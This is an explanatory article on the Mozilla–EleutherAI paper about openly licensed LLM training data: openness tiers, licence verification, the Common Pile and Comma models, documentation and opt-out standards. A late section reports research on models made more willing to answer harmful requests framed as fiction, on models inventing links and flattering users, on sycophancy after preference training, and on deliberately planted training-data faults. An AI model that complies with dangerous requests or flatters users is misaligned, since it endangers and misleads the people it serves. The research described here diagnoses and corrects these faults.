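# Aviya Skowron and the Mozilla–EleutherAI best practices for open language model training data

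## The convening, the paper and its definition of an open dataset

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to write from an enormous collection of text, its training dataset. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in that text. It thereby learns how language works and gains much of its knowledge of the world, as Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Modern pretraining datasets contain trillions of tokens, most of which developers take from the public internet, often without the copyright owners' permission.

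In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), Baack, Biderman and colleagues recommend ways to build, document, govern and release training datasets made from text that anyone may legally reuse. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, ran the project jointly with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and releases open language models. Aviya Skowron, EleutherAI's head of policy and ethics, was one of the project's four leads.

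The project responded to a decline in what AI companies disclosed about their training data. Google had described the data used to train T5, and Meta had done the same for the first LLaMA, but by the time of the paper, outsiders knew little about the datasets behind the most popular models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Baack and colleagues treat copyright lawsuits as one of several causes of the decline, and Mozilla adds competitive pressure. Neither tries to measure how much each cause contributed.

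### The organisers and the meeting

In 2020 EleutherAI released The Pile, an 800 GB dataset for pretraining, and said openly that it included unlicensed text already in wide use. The next year it released GPT-Neo. *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's announcement of The Pile's successor, calls GPT-Neo the first LLM whose creators had made its training data public. But several organisations told EleutherAI that they wanted to use The Pile and could not, for legal or ethical reasons. EleutherAI concluded that a dataset meant to be everyone's default had to consist of openly licensed text, and began work on the Common Pile.

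As of December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists Skowron as Head of Policy and Ethics and the only member of the policy team, which covers data governance, licensing and EleutherAI's dealings with AI policy. All Things Open's 2024 speaker biography, *Aviya Skowdron* (the misspelling is the conference's), mentions work on EU and US regulation and an affiliation with the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab at the Australian National University. Skowron also co-authored the Common Pile paper.

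The recommendations came out of the Dataset Convening, a meeting held in Amsterdam on 11 June 2024. Mozilla and EleutherAI invited 30 scholars and practitioners from open-source AI start-ups, non-profit laboratories and civil society groups. Mozilla's list of participants includes the chief executive of Creative Commons, which writes the most common open licences for text and images, and the chief science officer of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets. It also includes a lead architect from First Languages AI Reality, a project on Indigenous languages.

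Nobody on the list came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and nobody represented a publisher or a writers' union, although the paper recommends engaging unions of writers and artists. Copyright holders' interests were represented mostly by Spawning, a company that builds tools for opting out of AI training.

Participants worked from three case studies. One was the Common Pile, then unreleased, for which EleutherAI published a technical briefing and opened a public consultation at the event. The other two were Common Corpus, a multilingual text collection, and YouTube-Commons, a set of video transcripts, both from the French company Pleias. According to Mozilla, the same problems came up in almost every discussion: getting clean text out of PDFs, checking licence information by hand, dealing with copyright rules that differ between countries, and deciding what to do when someone withdraws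 consent.

The paper followed on 13 January 2025, according to the Mozilla Foundation's page for it (2025). It lists 39 authors at three levels, alphabetically within each. The four project leads are Stefan Baack and Kasia Odrozek of Mozilla and Stella Biderman and Skowron of EleutherAI, followed by 13 "top contributors" and 22 contributors. The paper does not attribute any passage or recommendation to a particular author, so its positions belong to the group.

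The group agreed on seven principles for dataset builders:

1. Foster a competitive LLM ecosystem, so that a handful of companies do not control the technology.
2. Make datasets reproducible, so that outsiders can audit them.
3. Minimise harm, and let people state their preferences about the use of their data.
4. Support diversity of languages and cultures.
5. Strive for reciprocity, so that the people and institutions who supply data get something back.
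6. Work with like-minded organisations such as Wikipedia and libraries.
7. Preserve data for the long term.

The paper sets out shared aims, but Baack and colleagues did not compare datasets that follow its recommendations with datasets that don't. They describe their purpose as capturing a "consensus that is starting to emerge" among people in the field. Those people were a selected group, and the case studies describe projects run by some of the paper's authors. Biderman and Skowron work at EleutherAI, and Pierre-Carl Langlais, a top contributor, co-founded Pleias. The paper is therefore good evidence of what open dataset builders find difficult and what they want, but much weaker evidence that their methods work.

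### Three kinds of openness

People call a dataset "open" for quite different reasons, and the paper separates three of them.

Anyone may use, change and share an **openly licensed dataset** and its components for any purpose, a standard that comes from the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition. Anyone may download an **open-access dataset** free of charge, whatever its licence. The builders of a **replicable dataset** disclose its sources and processing steps well enough for an outsider to produce a substantially similar version. Those sources must also be widely accessible, so a dataset built from a company's internal documents would not qualify, however well they were described.

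Baack and colleagues stack the three properties into tiers:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 ("fully open") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Openly licensed | No | No | Yes |
| Examples | C4, mC4 | The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

The "CR4" in the first column of the published figure is almost certainly a misprint for C4, which the text discusses by name. C4 is Google's cleaned-up selection from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and mC4 is its multilingual counterpart. Dolma comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, and FineWeb from Hugging Face. The Common Pile was still forthcoming when the paper appeared; EleutherAI released version 0.1 in June 2025.

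Every tier in this scheme requires documentation. A dataset that anyone can download but nobody can reconstruct doesn't qualify for any tier, and neither does a fully licensed collection whose builders never explained how they filtered it. This fits the second principle, since an auditor needs to know how the builders chose the text as well as what the text is.

The tiers also classify releases, so the same text can be in different tiers depending on how it is released. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, lists the English version of C4 with a download of about 202 kilobytes and a finished size of about 807 gigabytes. This release is in Tier 1 because the user receives instructions and code, then builds the dataset from Common Crawl, preferably on a distributed computing service because the cleaning takes so much processing. Ai2 later did the processing and put all 18 terabytes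 of C4 and mC4 on Hugging Face for anyone to download. By the paper's criteria, that copy belongs in Tier 2, although nobody's rights over the web pages in it have changed.

### The licence on the collection and the licence on the texts

Moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3 is the hard step, and people often misread licences in a way that makes it look easier. In some jurisdictions, a person who gathers and arranges existing material gains rights in the arrangement, such as the European Union's database right. The compiler can license those rights, but not the copyright in the individual texts, which belongs to someone else.

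The paper's example is Dolma, which Ai2 moved in April 2024 from its own, more restrictive licence to the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By). In *Making a switch* (2024), Ai2 told users that they could now copy, modify and redistribute Dolma if they credited it, but did not mention the copyright in the documents Dolma contains. As a result, many people took Dolma to be openly licensed.

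Open Data Commons states that ODC-By "only governs the rights over the Database", and gives the example of a database of images, each of which may have a separate licence. ODC-By therefore gives a Dolma user permission from Ai2, but not from a blogger whose posts Common Crawl collected. The user needs some other legal basis for copying those posts, such as an exception in copyright law.

Other datasets leave out the works themselves. LAION, which is used to train image models, consists of captions paired with the web addresses of images. A licence on that list doesn't cover the images, which a developer has to download before training. C4 in its original form has the same problem, because a licence on the code that builds a dataset doesn't cover the resulting text. Baack and colleagues therefore apply their definition to everything used in training, including material the official release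 doesn't contain. Without that rule, a builder could reach Tier 3 by publishing a list of links under an open licence.

### A 2026 case: Marin's 25 trillion tokens

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, shows how easily the old confusion could return at a much larger scale. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Its summary line describes the data as "permissively licensed".

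That phrase describes the collections. Marin accepts a dataset if its "creator", meaning whoever compiled it, has given it a broadly permissive licence or explicitly allowed model training. Most of the tokens come from a few large compilers (Ai2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and an EU-funded language project), who derived them from general public crawls such as Common Crawl. The rule mostly doesn't require permission from the people who wrote those web pages. Some smaller sources, including research papers from the Common Pile, do meet the stricter standard, but they aren't enough to qualify the whole collection for Tier 3.

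For part of the data, even the collection's licence is too restrictive to count as open. NVIDIA, one of the main suppliers, offers about 6.6 trillion tokens in its *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, just over half of them English text from Common Crawl. Users must first agree to use the data only for model training. In the agreement, NVIDIA (2025) also forbids them to redistribute the data and states that it grants no rights in any copyrighted material in the dataset. NVIDIA limits users to model training because it reasons that US law protects this as fair use. Whether or not a court would accept that argument, the dataset is not openly licensed in the paper's sense, because people may not share it and may use it for only one purpose.

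Marin does far better on replicability. Its team publishes the processing code and the list of sources, with licences and version information. A related release, Open Athena's *Snowball Hugging Face row replay*, contains pointers to the exact rows that went into Snowball, a pretraining store made with Marin's pipeline, but not the text itself. The pointers cover 95 sources and between 90.4% and 92.9% of the store's 10.4 trillion tokens. The rest came from sources the pointers can't cover, for instance because the team transformed the text or no public original exists on Hugging Face. That is probably enough to meet the "substantially similar" standard, as long as the original hosts keep the files online.

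Open access is the hardest criterion to apply to Marin. Marin deliberately doesn't republish the data it uses, so that the original creators keep control and get the credit; a user downloads each part from its own source. By the precedent of C4, Marin's collection is a very well-documented Tier 1 dataset. The paper puts C4 in Tier 1 even though anyone could get its raw material from Common Crawl, so by the same reasoning Marin's collection doesn't reach Tier 2 just because nearly all its parts are available somewhere. Held's account of the selection rule is accurate and would mislead only a reader who takes "permissively licensed" to cover the texts.

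### Openness, legality and ethics

A dataset's tier does not determine whether using it is legal or ethical. Baack and colleagues treat openness, legal compliance and ethics as separate matters that overlap and sometimes conflict. Compliance means following copyright, privacy and contract law. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply many of those rules to AI, so every developer accepts some legal risk, and developers differ in how much they will accept. Ethics covers wider questions, such as who benefits from a dataset and what happens to people it harms.

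A dataset can be legal to train on without being open. The EU and Japan allow training on copyrighted works under certain restrictions, so a developer there may be able to train legally on scraped text that no one has licensed for reuse.

Pleias built YouTube-Commons from transcripts of videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse with credit, and it excluded no video because of its content. The collection passes the licensing test on the uploaders' word. But the paper also advises builders to state their values and look for material that conflicts with them. Checking licences can't identify such material, because an abusive speech can carry the same licence as a chemistry lecture.

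Some participants at the convening had restricted access to their datasets because the people represented in them asked for it. Baack and colleagues accept this, and observe that restricted datasets tend to be smaller and more personal, such as recordings of living singers. Such a dataset may treat its contributors better than any in Tier 3, but it would still have no place in the table.

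## Establishing what each text's licence allows

To reach the paper's top tier, a builder has to know who holds the copyright in every text and what they have permitted. No public register records this. The evidence is in web page footers, upload forms, library catalogues and decades of printed copyright registers, and Baack and colleagues say that finding it is often "artisanal" work.

### Web pages and uploads

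Creative Commons licences are the easiest to find because publishers usually mark them with a standard identifier in a page's HTML. EleutherAI searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for these identifiers with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. It ignored other open licences because people word them in too many ways. Initial filtering left 259,728,610 pages containing about 222 billion words.

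A match shows only that a Creative Commons statement appears somewhere on the page. For example, a newspaper might illustrate an ordinary copyrighted article with someone else's photograph, released under CC BY (the Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with credit). The credit line under the photograph would trigger a match and make the article look free to use. Baack and colleagues knew of no automatic way to tell which item on a page a licence covers.

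So EleutherAI and its partners manually checked the 1,000 apparently open web domains that supplied the most text. They kept only the 537 where the licence covered all of the text, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues. The released web subset has about 51 million pages, a fifth of the earlier count, but much of that drop probably comes from removing duplicates, since the same page can appear in many snapshots.

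The search also misses pages that qualify. Many sites show their licence as an image badge, which text-matching tools handle badly. Other site owners write notices such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY", and software can't tell which they meant.

A correctly read licence is no use if whoever granted it had no right to. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for reposting a copyrighted work and labelling it as open. At the time of the January 2025 paper, EleutherAI was choosing YouTube videos by the licence the uploader had declared, and had not verified those declarations. For the release, it switched to a hand-picked list of more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material, and transcribed over 1.1 million of their videos. It left out YouTube-Commons, one of the convening's own case studies, because of licence laundering. It also dropped wikis that seemed to consist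 largely of song lyrics or transcripts.

Licences are much easier to establish for some sources. Authors must choose a licence when they upload a paper to the preprint server arXiv, so the builder can look it up there, but only about 321,000 of more than 2.4 million papers had one that qualified. For code, Kandpal and colleagues used existing software to detect licences and required every licence found in a repository to be open.

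These checks reduce the errors but do not eliminate them. According to the model card for *Comma v0.1-2T*, a language model trained on the Common Pile, EleutherAI cannot guarantee that all the training text was openly licensed.

### Unrenewed American books

The United States once required copyright owners to renew their rights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms* explains that the first term lasted 28 years, and that an owner who did not file for renewal in its final year lost protection permanently. The New York Public Library transcribed the government's printed registers, and its *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) counts about 642,000 book registrations and only 162,000 renewals. The other 480,000 books are probably in the public domain. EleutherAI wants them because they are newer than the books whose full copyright term has ended, and older books contain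 more of the language and prejudices of their time.

Baack and colleagues are inconsistent about which years the renewal requirement covers. They say NYPL's 480,000 books date from 1929 to 1989, describe EleutherAI's search as covering 1929 to 1978, and elsewhere say that owners of works from 1929 to 1964 had to renew after 20 years. NYPL's figure is for 1923 to 1963, and renewal was due after 28 years, not 20. The end date matters most because copyrights from 1964 to 1977 renewed automatically, so a book from 1970 with no renewal on file is still protected until the end of 2065. A dataset builder who relied on renewal searches up to 1978 would wrongly release books from those 14 years. Copyright in renewed works lasts 95 years, so by 2026 everything published in the US before 1931 is in the public domain, whether or not anyone renewed it.

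EleutherAI looks for unrenewed books by comparing NYPL's lists of registrations and renewals to find registrations with no matching renewal. NYPL's dataset *cce renewals* (2019) separates out the registration numbers and dates so that software can match the records. Matching is still hard because the Copyright Office changed its numbering system several times, so a number may not be unique, and because there are scanning errors and wrongly completed forms. The procedure sorts books into those with a clear renewal, those that need investigation, and those that apparently never had one.

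Some renewal records are just running text. EleutherAI uses a language model from Nous Research to extract the details, and tested it on records where the answers were known. The model got 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right. It did worse on authors and dates, but Baack and colleagues say that those mistakes can't put a copyrighted book on the public domain list. For that to happen, by their reasoning, the model has to get both the title and the number wrong:

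(1 − 0.9658) × (1 − 0.9720) = 0.0342 × 0.0280 ≈ 0.00096

That is 0.096%, or about 406 of the 424,059 books they apply the rate to. They round the rate down to 0.09% and report about 380 books.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the errors are independent, and they may well not be. A smudged or badly scanned entry could cause errors in both the title and the number. If every entry with a wrong number also had a wrong title, the error rate would be 2.8%, or about 11,900 books.

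The calculation also seems to use the wrong base. Only a renewed book can end up on the list this way, so the rate should apply to the renewals the model read, not the books on the list. NYPL's yearly table has about 151,000 renewals for 1929 to 1963. Even if the model had read all of them, the expected number of mistakes would be about 145 if the errors were independent and 4,200 if they fully coincided.

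This calculation leaves out other errors, which could easily be larger. In preliminary tests, a language model judged ambiguous matches correctly 98.6% of the time. Congress restored copyright in some foreign works in 1996, including works whose owners had missed the renewal deadline. An unrenewed book can also contain older material that is still protected, as NYPL notes. Baack and colleagues want a legal "safe harbor" in which builders could correct such mistakes. The question is mostly hypothetical so far, because the Common Pile's first release has no collection of unrenewed books. It uses books from before 1929 and others that libraries or Project Gutenberg, a volunteer digitisation project, had already identified as public domain.

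### Getting a usable copy

A book can be free of copyright and still be unavailable. Many such books have never been scanned. Google, working with libraries, scanned a large share of the rest, but it doesn't offer unrestricted bulk access even to books it considers public domain. Organisations that get access often have to sign agreements limiting what they may do with the files. EleutherAI had identified roughly 500,000 books that it believed to be free of copyright, but did not know how many had an accessible scan.

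A scan is also only a picture of a page, which optical character recognition (OCR) must turn into text, and older OCR software makes many mistakes. According to *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's announcement of the release, the dataset includes almost 300,000 public domain books from the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive, many of them processed with outdated OCR. Before training, Kandpal and colleagues removed documents with too many improbable words, along with duplicates and toxic text. This cleaning cut the pre-1929 collection from 73.8 to 46.3 gigabytes.

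In 2025 Mozilla and EleutherAI released two toolkits for converting source material to text. One uses Docling to convert PDFs, Word files and web pages into a simple text format, with OCR where necessary, and can process files in batches. The other transcribes audio with Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model, on the builder's own machine, so that private recordings don't have to go to a commercial service. Both are useful to someone who already has the files and the right to use them, but neither helps find out who owns a text or obtain a scan from Google.

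### Stricter and looser rules

EleutherAI is based in the US and applies US law to books, so it can use a simple publication cutoff. Pleias wanted its Common Corpus to be usable in both the US and Europe. In most of Europe, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the publication date alone doesn't show whether a book is still protected, and checking when millions of authors died is slow. As a precaution, the company mostly limited the first release to texts from before 1884. This excluded more than four decades of books that EleutherAI could use.

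Pleias began Common Corpus with French material and added other languages with partners that included the French Ministry of Culture, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. It took only PDFs that already contained OCR text, and has since worked on software to correct the OCR errors. Later it added openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues found that Common Corpus doesn't keep full licence information for each document across all its sources, and that it draws on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers with known licensing errors. *Dynaword* (2025), a proposal for datasets that grow continuously, criticises the OCR quality and says that Pleias had not published enough of its processing for others to reproduce the collection. Every tier requires replicability, so if that is right, Common Corpus did not clearly belong in the top tier, where Baack and colleagues had placed it.

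KL3M, another dataset for training language models, is stricter about licences and excludes share-alike text, which anyone may reuse if they release adaptations on the same terms. Wikipedia is the best-known example. The objection is that each Wikipedia contributor keeps their own copyright and could sue over a breach of those terms, and nobody has settled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. EleutherAI accepts share-alike text because it meets the Open Definition.

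Share-alike text from Wikipedia, its sister sites and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange supplied about 22% of the tokens used to train the first Comma model. KL3M, which leaves out such text, consists almost entirely of government documents.

Builders still disagree about how to treat share-alike licences. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) accepts them for a collection of 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, and deals with the detection problem by taking text from established providers whose licensing can be verified. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a project that classes share-alike articles as not permissive, alongside non-commercial ones. Its author found no settled answer on whether a model trained on such articles may carry an open licence, and did not release the version trained on all of them.

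### What the Common Pile contains

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from 30 sources. They accepted public domain works, CC BY, CC BY-SA (its share-alike version) and open software licences, and rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. They also left out text written by language models trained on unlicensed data, because it is unclear whether anyone can validly license that text.

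The advertised eight terabytes overstate how much there is to train on. Computer code makes up 63% of the raw collection and patents another 13%. Filtering and removing duplicates leaves 1.84 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Marin's collection, which mostly lacks the authors' permission, is about 55 times larger.

The amount of text in a source also doesn't show how useful it is, so the team trained a small model on each large source and used the results to decide how often to repeat it. Research papers from one collection, peS2o, made up 27% of the training tokens. The four collections of public domain books made up 2%, even though books need some of the hardest legal work. Newer books whose copyright was not renewed might be more valuable, but nobody has tested that.

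### Models trained on openly licensed text

EleutherAI built the Common Pile partly to disprove some leading AI companies' claim that nobody can train a good model without copyrighted material.

To compare several datasets, Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 28 billion tokens from each dataset. They then averaged each model's scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

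| Training dataset | Text openly licensed? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | Yes, with some doubtful metadata | 37.6 |
| The Pile | No | 39.6 |
| Common Pile (filtered) | Yes | 40.8 |
| OSCAR | No | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | No | 43.7 |

The Common Pile performed best among the open collections, though the comparison is a little unfair to Common Corpus, which is multilingual and has much less English text, because the tests were in English. Of the unlicensed collections, FineWeb was clearly better than the Common Pile. EleutherAI attributes this to quantity in its announcement, because FineWeb's builders started with far more text and could keep only the best. Kandpal and colleagues point to subject matter, because the gap was widest on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense on which training on personal blogs, hobbies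 and sport helps. If quantity is the problem, time will help, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. The subject-matter explanation is less encouraging, because people seldom put open licences on hobby blogs, and more patents and research papers won't replace them.

The team then trained two full-size models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. It compared them with models of the same size and training length, mostly from 2023. The 1-trillion-token version averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, compared with 54.5 for OpenLLaMA, the best of the five other models, and 53.4 for Meta's first LLaMA.

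That narrow lead comes entirely from programming. Two of the 11 tests involve writing code, and Comma did much better than its rivals on both, as one might expect from a dataset rich in code. On the other nine, Comma averaged 58.9, while four of the five rivals averaged between 59.7 and 59.9. On HellaSwag it scored 62.6 against LLaMA's 76.2. "Comparable" fairly describes the overall result, but Comma is good at code and academic knowledge and weaker on everyday life.

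The 2-trillion-token version averaged 57.4, ahead of Llama 2 at 55.8 and behind DeepSeek's model at 58.8. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team had to go through the same mixture twice, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times. Kandpal and colleagues think a better mixture would have improved the score. Still, the repetition shows how quickly the supply of usable text runs out. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the tests used for the smaller run.

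These experiments refute the claim that openly licensed text can't produce a useful model, but they don't show that it can produce a leading one. The evidence from 2026 doesn't change this. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to make models less likely to reproduce copyrighted text, introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. TinyComma beat other open models of its size, but scored below the 7-billion-parameter Comma models and below the models the researchers class as "risky" on copyright grounds. This result is encouraging for small models but is little evidence about large ones. The builders of large open models, including Marin and NVIDIA, have mostly kept using the general web.

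### Tasks for later training

In *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026), David Hall of Open Athena objects that open developers have no stock of tasks comparable to the web. Developers now put much of their effort into the stages after pretraining, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Each task needs an environment, a goal, tools, and a way to grade the result. People have stored documents for centuries, but they have rarely preserved their work in a form that a machine can attempt again from the same starting point.

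Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions, written requests and automatic tests, but even there few records become usable tasks. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, began with more than 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had both a linked request and a changed test, and only 2,294 of those became tasks that would run. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds as faulty. The information a good task needs was often never written down, so searching can't recover it.

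Scraping without permission doesn't solve this problem either, so the problem is no reason to prefer unlicensed text for pretraining. But it does limit what better licensing can achieve. A rich company can pay people to build tasks, while a non-profit that has spent two years clearing rights to documents still has to find money for the next stage. The Common Pile includes a few gigabytes of task-like data, about 0.5% of what Comma was trained on. The released Comma models have had no later training to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. EleutherAI has said it is interested in openly licensed data for that purpose.

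## Documentation, opt-outs and removal after release

A dataset's users have to trust the builder about where the texts came from, unless the builder kept records. Baack and colleagues want builders to record the origin of each text and why they believed they could use it, and to explain how they processed the collection. Builders also need these records to find and remove a text when someone objects to its use.

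### What to record

For each text, Baack and colleagues want the web address, the crawl date, the HTTP headers (technical details that a server sends with a page), useful metadata from the page's HTML, the permissions, and how the builder determined them. They recommend recording licences as SPDX identifiers, which are standard codes that software can read. A record for an invented blog post about beekeeping might look like this:

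| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text ID | bee-000417 |
| Address | The "winter hives" page on the beekeeper's site |
| Crawl date | 14 March 2025 |
| HTTP headers | Last modified 2 February 2024; no restriction on AI use |
| Crawler rules on that date | All crawlers allowed |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 |
| How determined | Licence link in the page footer; a person checked that it covers the site's text |
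| Processing | Menus and email addresses removed; passed toxicity filter |
| Dataset version | 1.0 |

Suppose a publisher complains that the beekeeper copied this post from a book. The builder can find the text by its address and remove it. The record also shows that the builder relied on the site's footer for permission, so the beekeeper's other posts need checking too. The record can't prove that this permission was valid. If a model repeats a strange claim about hives, an outsider can find the post, confirm that version 1.0 contained it, and compare it with an archived copy of the page from March 2025. Without the record, the builder and the outsider would have to search the whole dataset for similar wording.

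Builders should also explain why they chose each source and applied each filter, and publish their code. A filter that deletes pages containing certain words might remove medical articles about anatomy, and an outsider needs to know the filter's purpose to tell whether that was a mistake. If people labelled the data, the builder should describe their recruitment, working conditions and instructions.

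Baack and colleagues want the source material, prompts and models used to produce synthetic text to be documented. If the models aren't identified, nobody else can apply EleutherAI's rule against using text from models trained on unlicensed data.

### Tracing a model's behaviour to its data

In 2026 Ai2 published two accounts of outside researchers using its open data to explain how models behave. Ai2 was promoting its own releases, but both cases show what outsiders can do with this much access.

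Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who wanted to know which texts had taught Ai2's Olmo 3 model to reason about people's feelings and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much one training document affected a model's answer to a question. Olmo 3's dataset, Dolma 3, has about 1.26 billion documents, so they sampled about 5.68 million from 576 categories and scored each category's influence on four tests.

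Literature, customer support conversations and question-and-answer threads had an unusually strong influence on scores on the social reasoning test. Explanatory writing, such as technical documentation, mattered more for the tests of science and factual knowledge. The researchers then made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is stronger evidence than the influence estimates alone, though it covers only one category and one test of social reasoning.

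The other case concerns preference training, a later stage in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined Dolci, Ai2's collection of about 260,000 such pairs. It ran the pairs through a model to find which of the model's internal concepts separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones, then used the results to predict which behaviours training would strengthen. *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the predictions closely matched what the models learned (R² = 0.9).

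Training on Dolci improved models' general performance but made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response complied with a dangerous request presented as fiction, while the rejected response refused. Fixing these pairs restored the safeguards and kept a similar gain in performance. Goodfire only partly fixed the models' tendencies to invent web links and to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Ai2 presents the work as a study of Olmo, but Goodfire says it mostly trained Llama models on Ai2's data.

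In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind Goodfire's account, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also tested the method on faults they had planted. They altered the data for 5% of prompts to teach a model unwanted habits, such as overconfidence or bringing up goblins. Their corrections greatly reduced the habits, but their effectiveness varied by habit.

Records of synthetic data have been useful too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 agreed with users sycophantically more than twice as often after preference training. Because Ai2 had documented how it made the preference pairs, the researchers could train on different subsets of them separately. Pairs that matched a large model's response against a much smaller model's caused more sycophancy than pairs that a GPT model had judged.

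Many behaviours may have no such identifiable source. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments with the instruction data that Olmo 3 learns from before preference training. Many behaviours reappeared even when the researchers trained on only a narrow part of the data, such as coding examples. Their best guess is that this training makes the model act like an assistant, which brings the behaviours with it. Refusal was the main exception, which fits Goodfire's success with harmful requests.

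All these researchers needed the exact training examples, and some needed to know how Ai2 had produced them. None needed the original writers' permission, so a Tier 2 dataset was enough.

### Two ways to refuse collection

A website can block AI crawlers by refusing to send them its pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a one-click setting for this. A website can also publish a preference signal, which crawlers can ignore. The oldest and most common signal is robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site.

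Baack and colleagues argue that blocking works but makes the open web smaller for everyone. They also see a problem with robots.txt, which controls who may visit a site but not what they may do with the text. Many owners who object to AI training therefore block Common Crawl completely, although researchers and non-profits also use its archive.

Openly licensed text can still come with an opt-out. For example, a blogger might publish under CC BY but use robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. The licence lets anyone reuse the text, but Baack and colleagues tell builders to respect robots.txt as well, so a builder who follows their advice would leave the blog out.

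### The standard that did not arrive

The paper's authors expected AI developers to need machine-readable opt-out standards by August 2025 to comply with the EU's AI Act, and hoped they would agree on common ones. The most direct attempt at a common standard comes from a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences* show that in July 2025 the group still aimed to submit its drafts in August. In September it moved the deadline to August 2026, according to its official history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. By November it had failed to agree on a text and was "back to square one" (IETF, *Session Summary*, 2025).

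The group then dropped many of the disputed terms. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), in its draft of 19 August, defines only two uses that a site can allow or refuse: training generative AI models, and search. Paul Keller was also a top contributor to the Mozilla–EleutherAI paper. Under the draft, "train-ai=n, search=y" would mean that a page may be used for search but not to train generative AI models. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. The definitions still lack the group's consensus, and recipients can choose whether to follow a preference.

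The European Commission has been seeking agreement on a list of opt-out methods. EU law lets companies train on copyrighted works they can lawfully access unless the owner has refused in machine-readable form, but people disagree about which forms should count. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) records that the Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026. The participants disagreed and the Commission delayed a second workshop, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which argues the technology industry's side.

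The Disruptive Competition Project rejects every opt-out method except robots.txt. One of its better arguments is that online platforms routinely strip out opt-outs stored inside image files when they compress the images. But a robots.txt opt-out is also lost when someone copies the work elsewhere, because the file stays on the original site.

In October 2026 there was still "no agreed standard", according to Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), which also says that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. For now, robots.txt remains the nearest thing to a common rule. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised that their crawlers will obey robots.txt. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* that the EU's data protection board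 has also advised developers to avoid sites that use it to block scraping. That advice was still open for comment in October.

### What respecting opt-outs costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages from Common Crawl, and removed every page from sites that, as of January 2025, blocked any of a list of AI crawlers. This reduced the number of tokens by 8%. Similar estimates for C4, Dolma and another web dataset in April 2024 were 5% to 7%.

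They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the opted-out pages and one without. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without those pages averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5. The lead comes from a single test, Winogrande. On the other nine, the model trained without the opted-out pages was only about 0.3 points behind. Removing another 1,158 news sites also made almost no difference.

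Excluding opted-out data reduced performance more in some specialised areas. The model trained without this data did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions altered to mislead it. It also did worse on medical knowledge, because major medical publishers block AI crawlers.

These results probably understate how much text site owners withhold. Common Crawl already obeys robots.txt when it collects a page, so FineWeb-Edu never contained pages from sites that were blocking Common Crawl at the time. Neither model was trained on that text, so the comparison can't measure the effect of losing it. The experiment also used small models, and opt-outs were rising quickly when Fan and colleagues took their snapshot.

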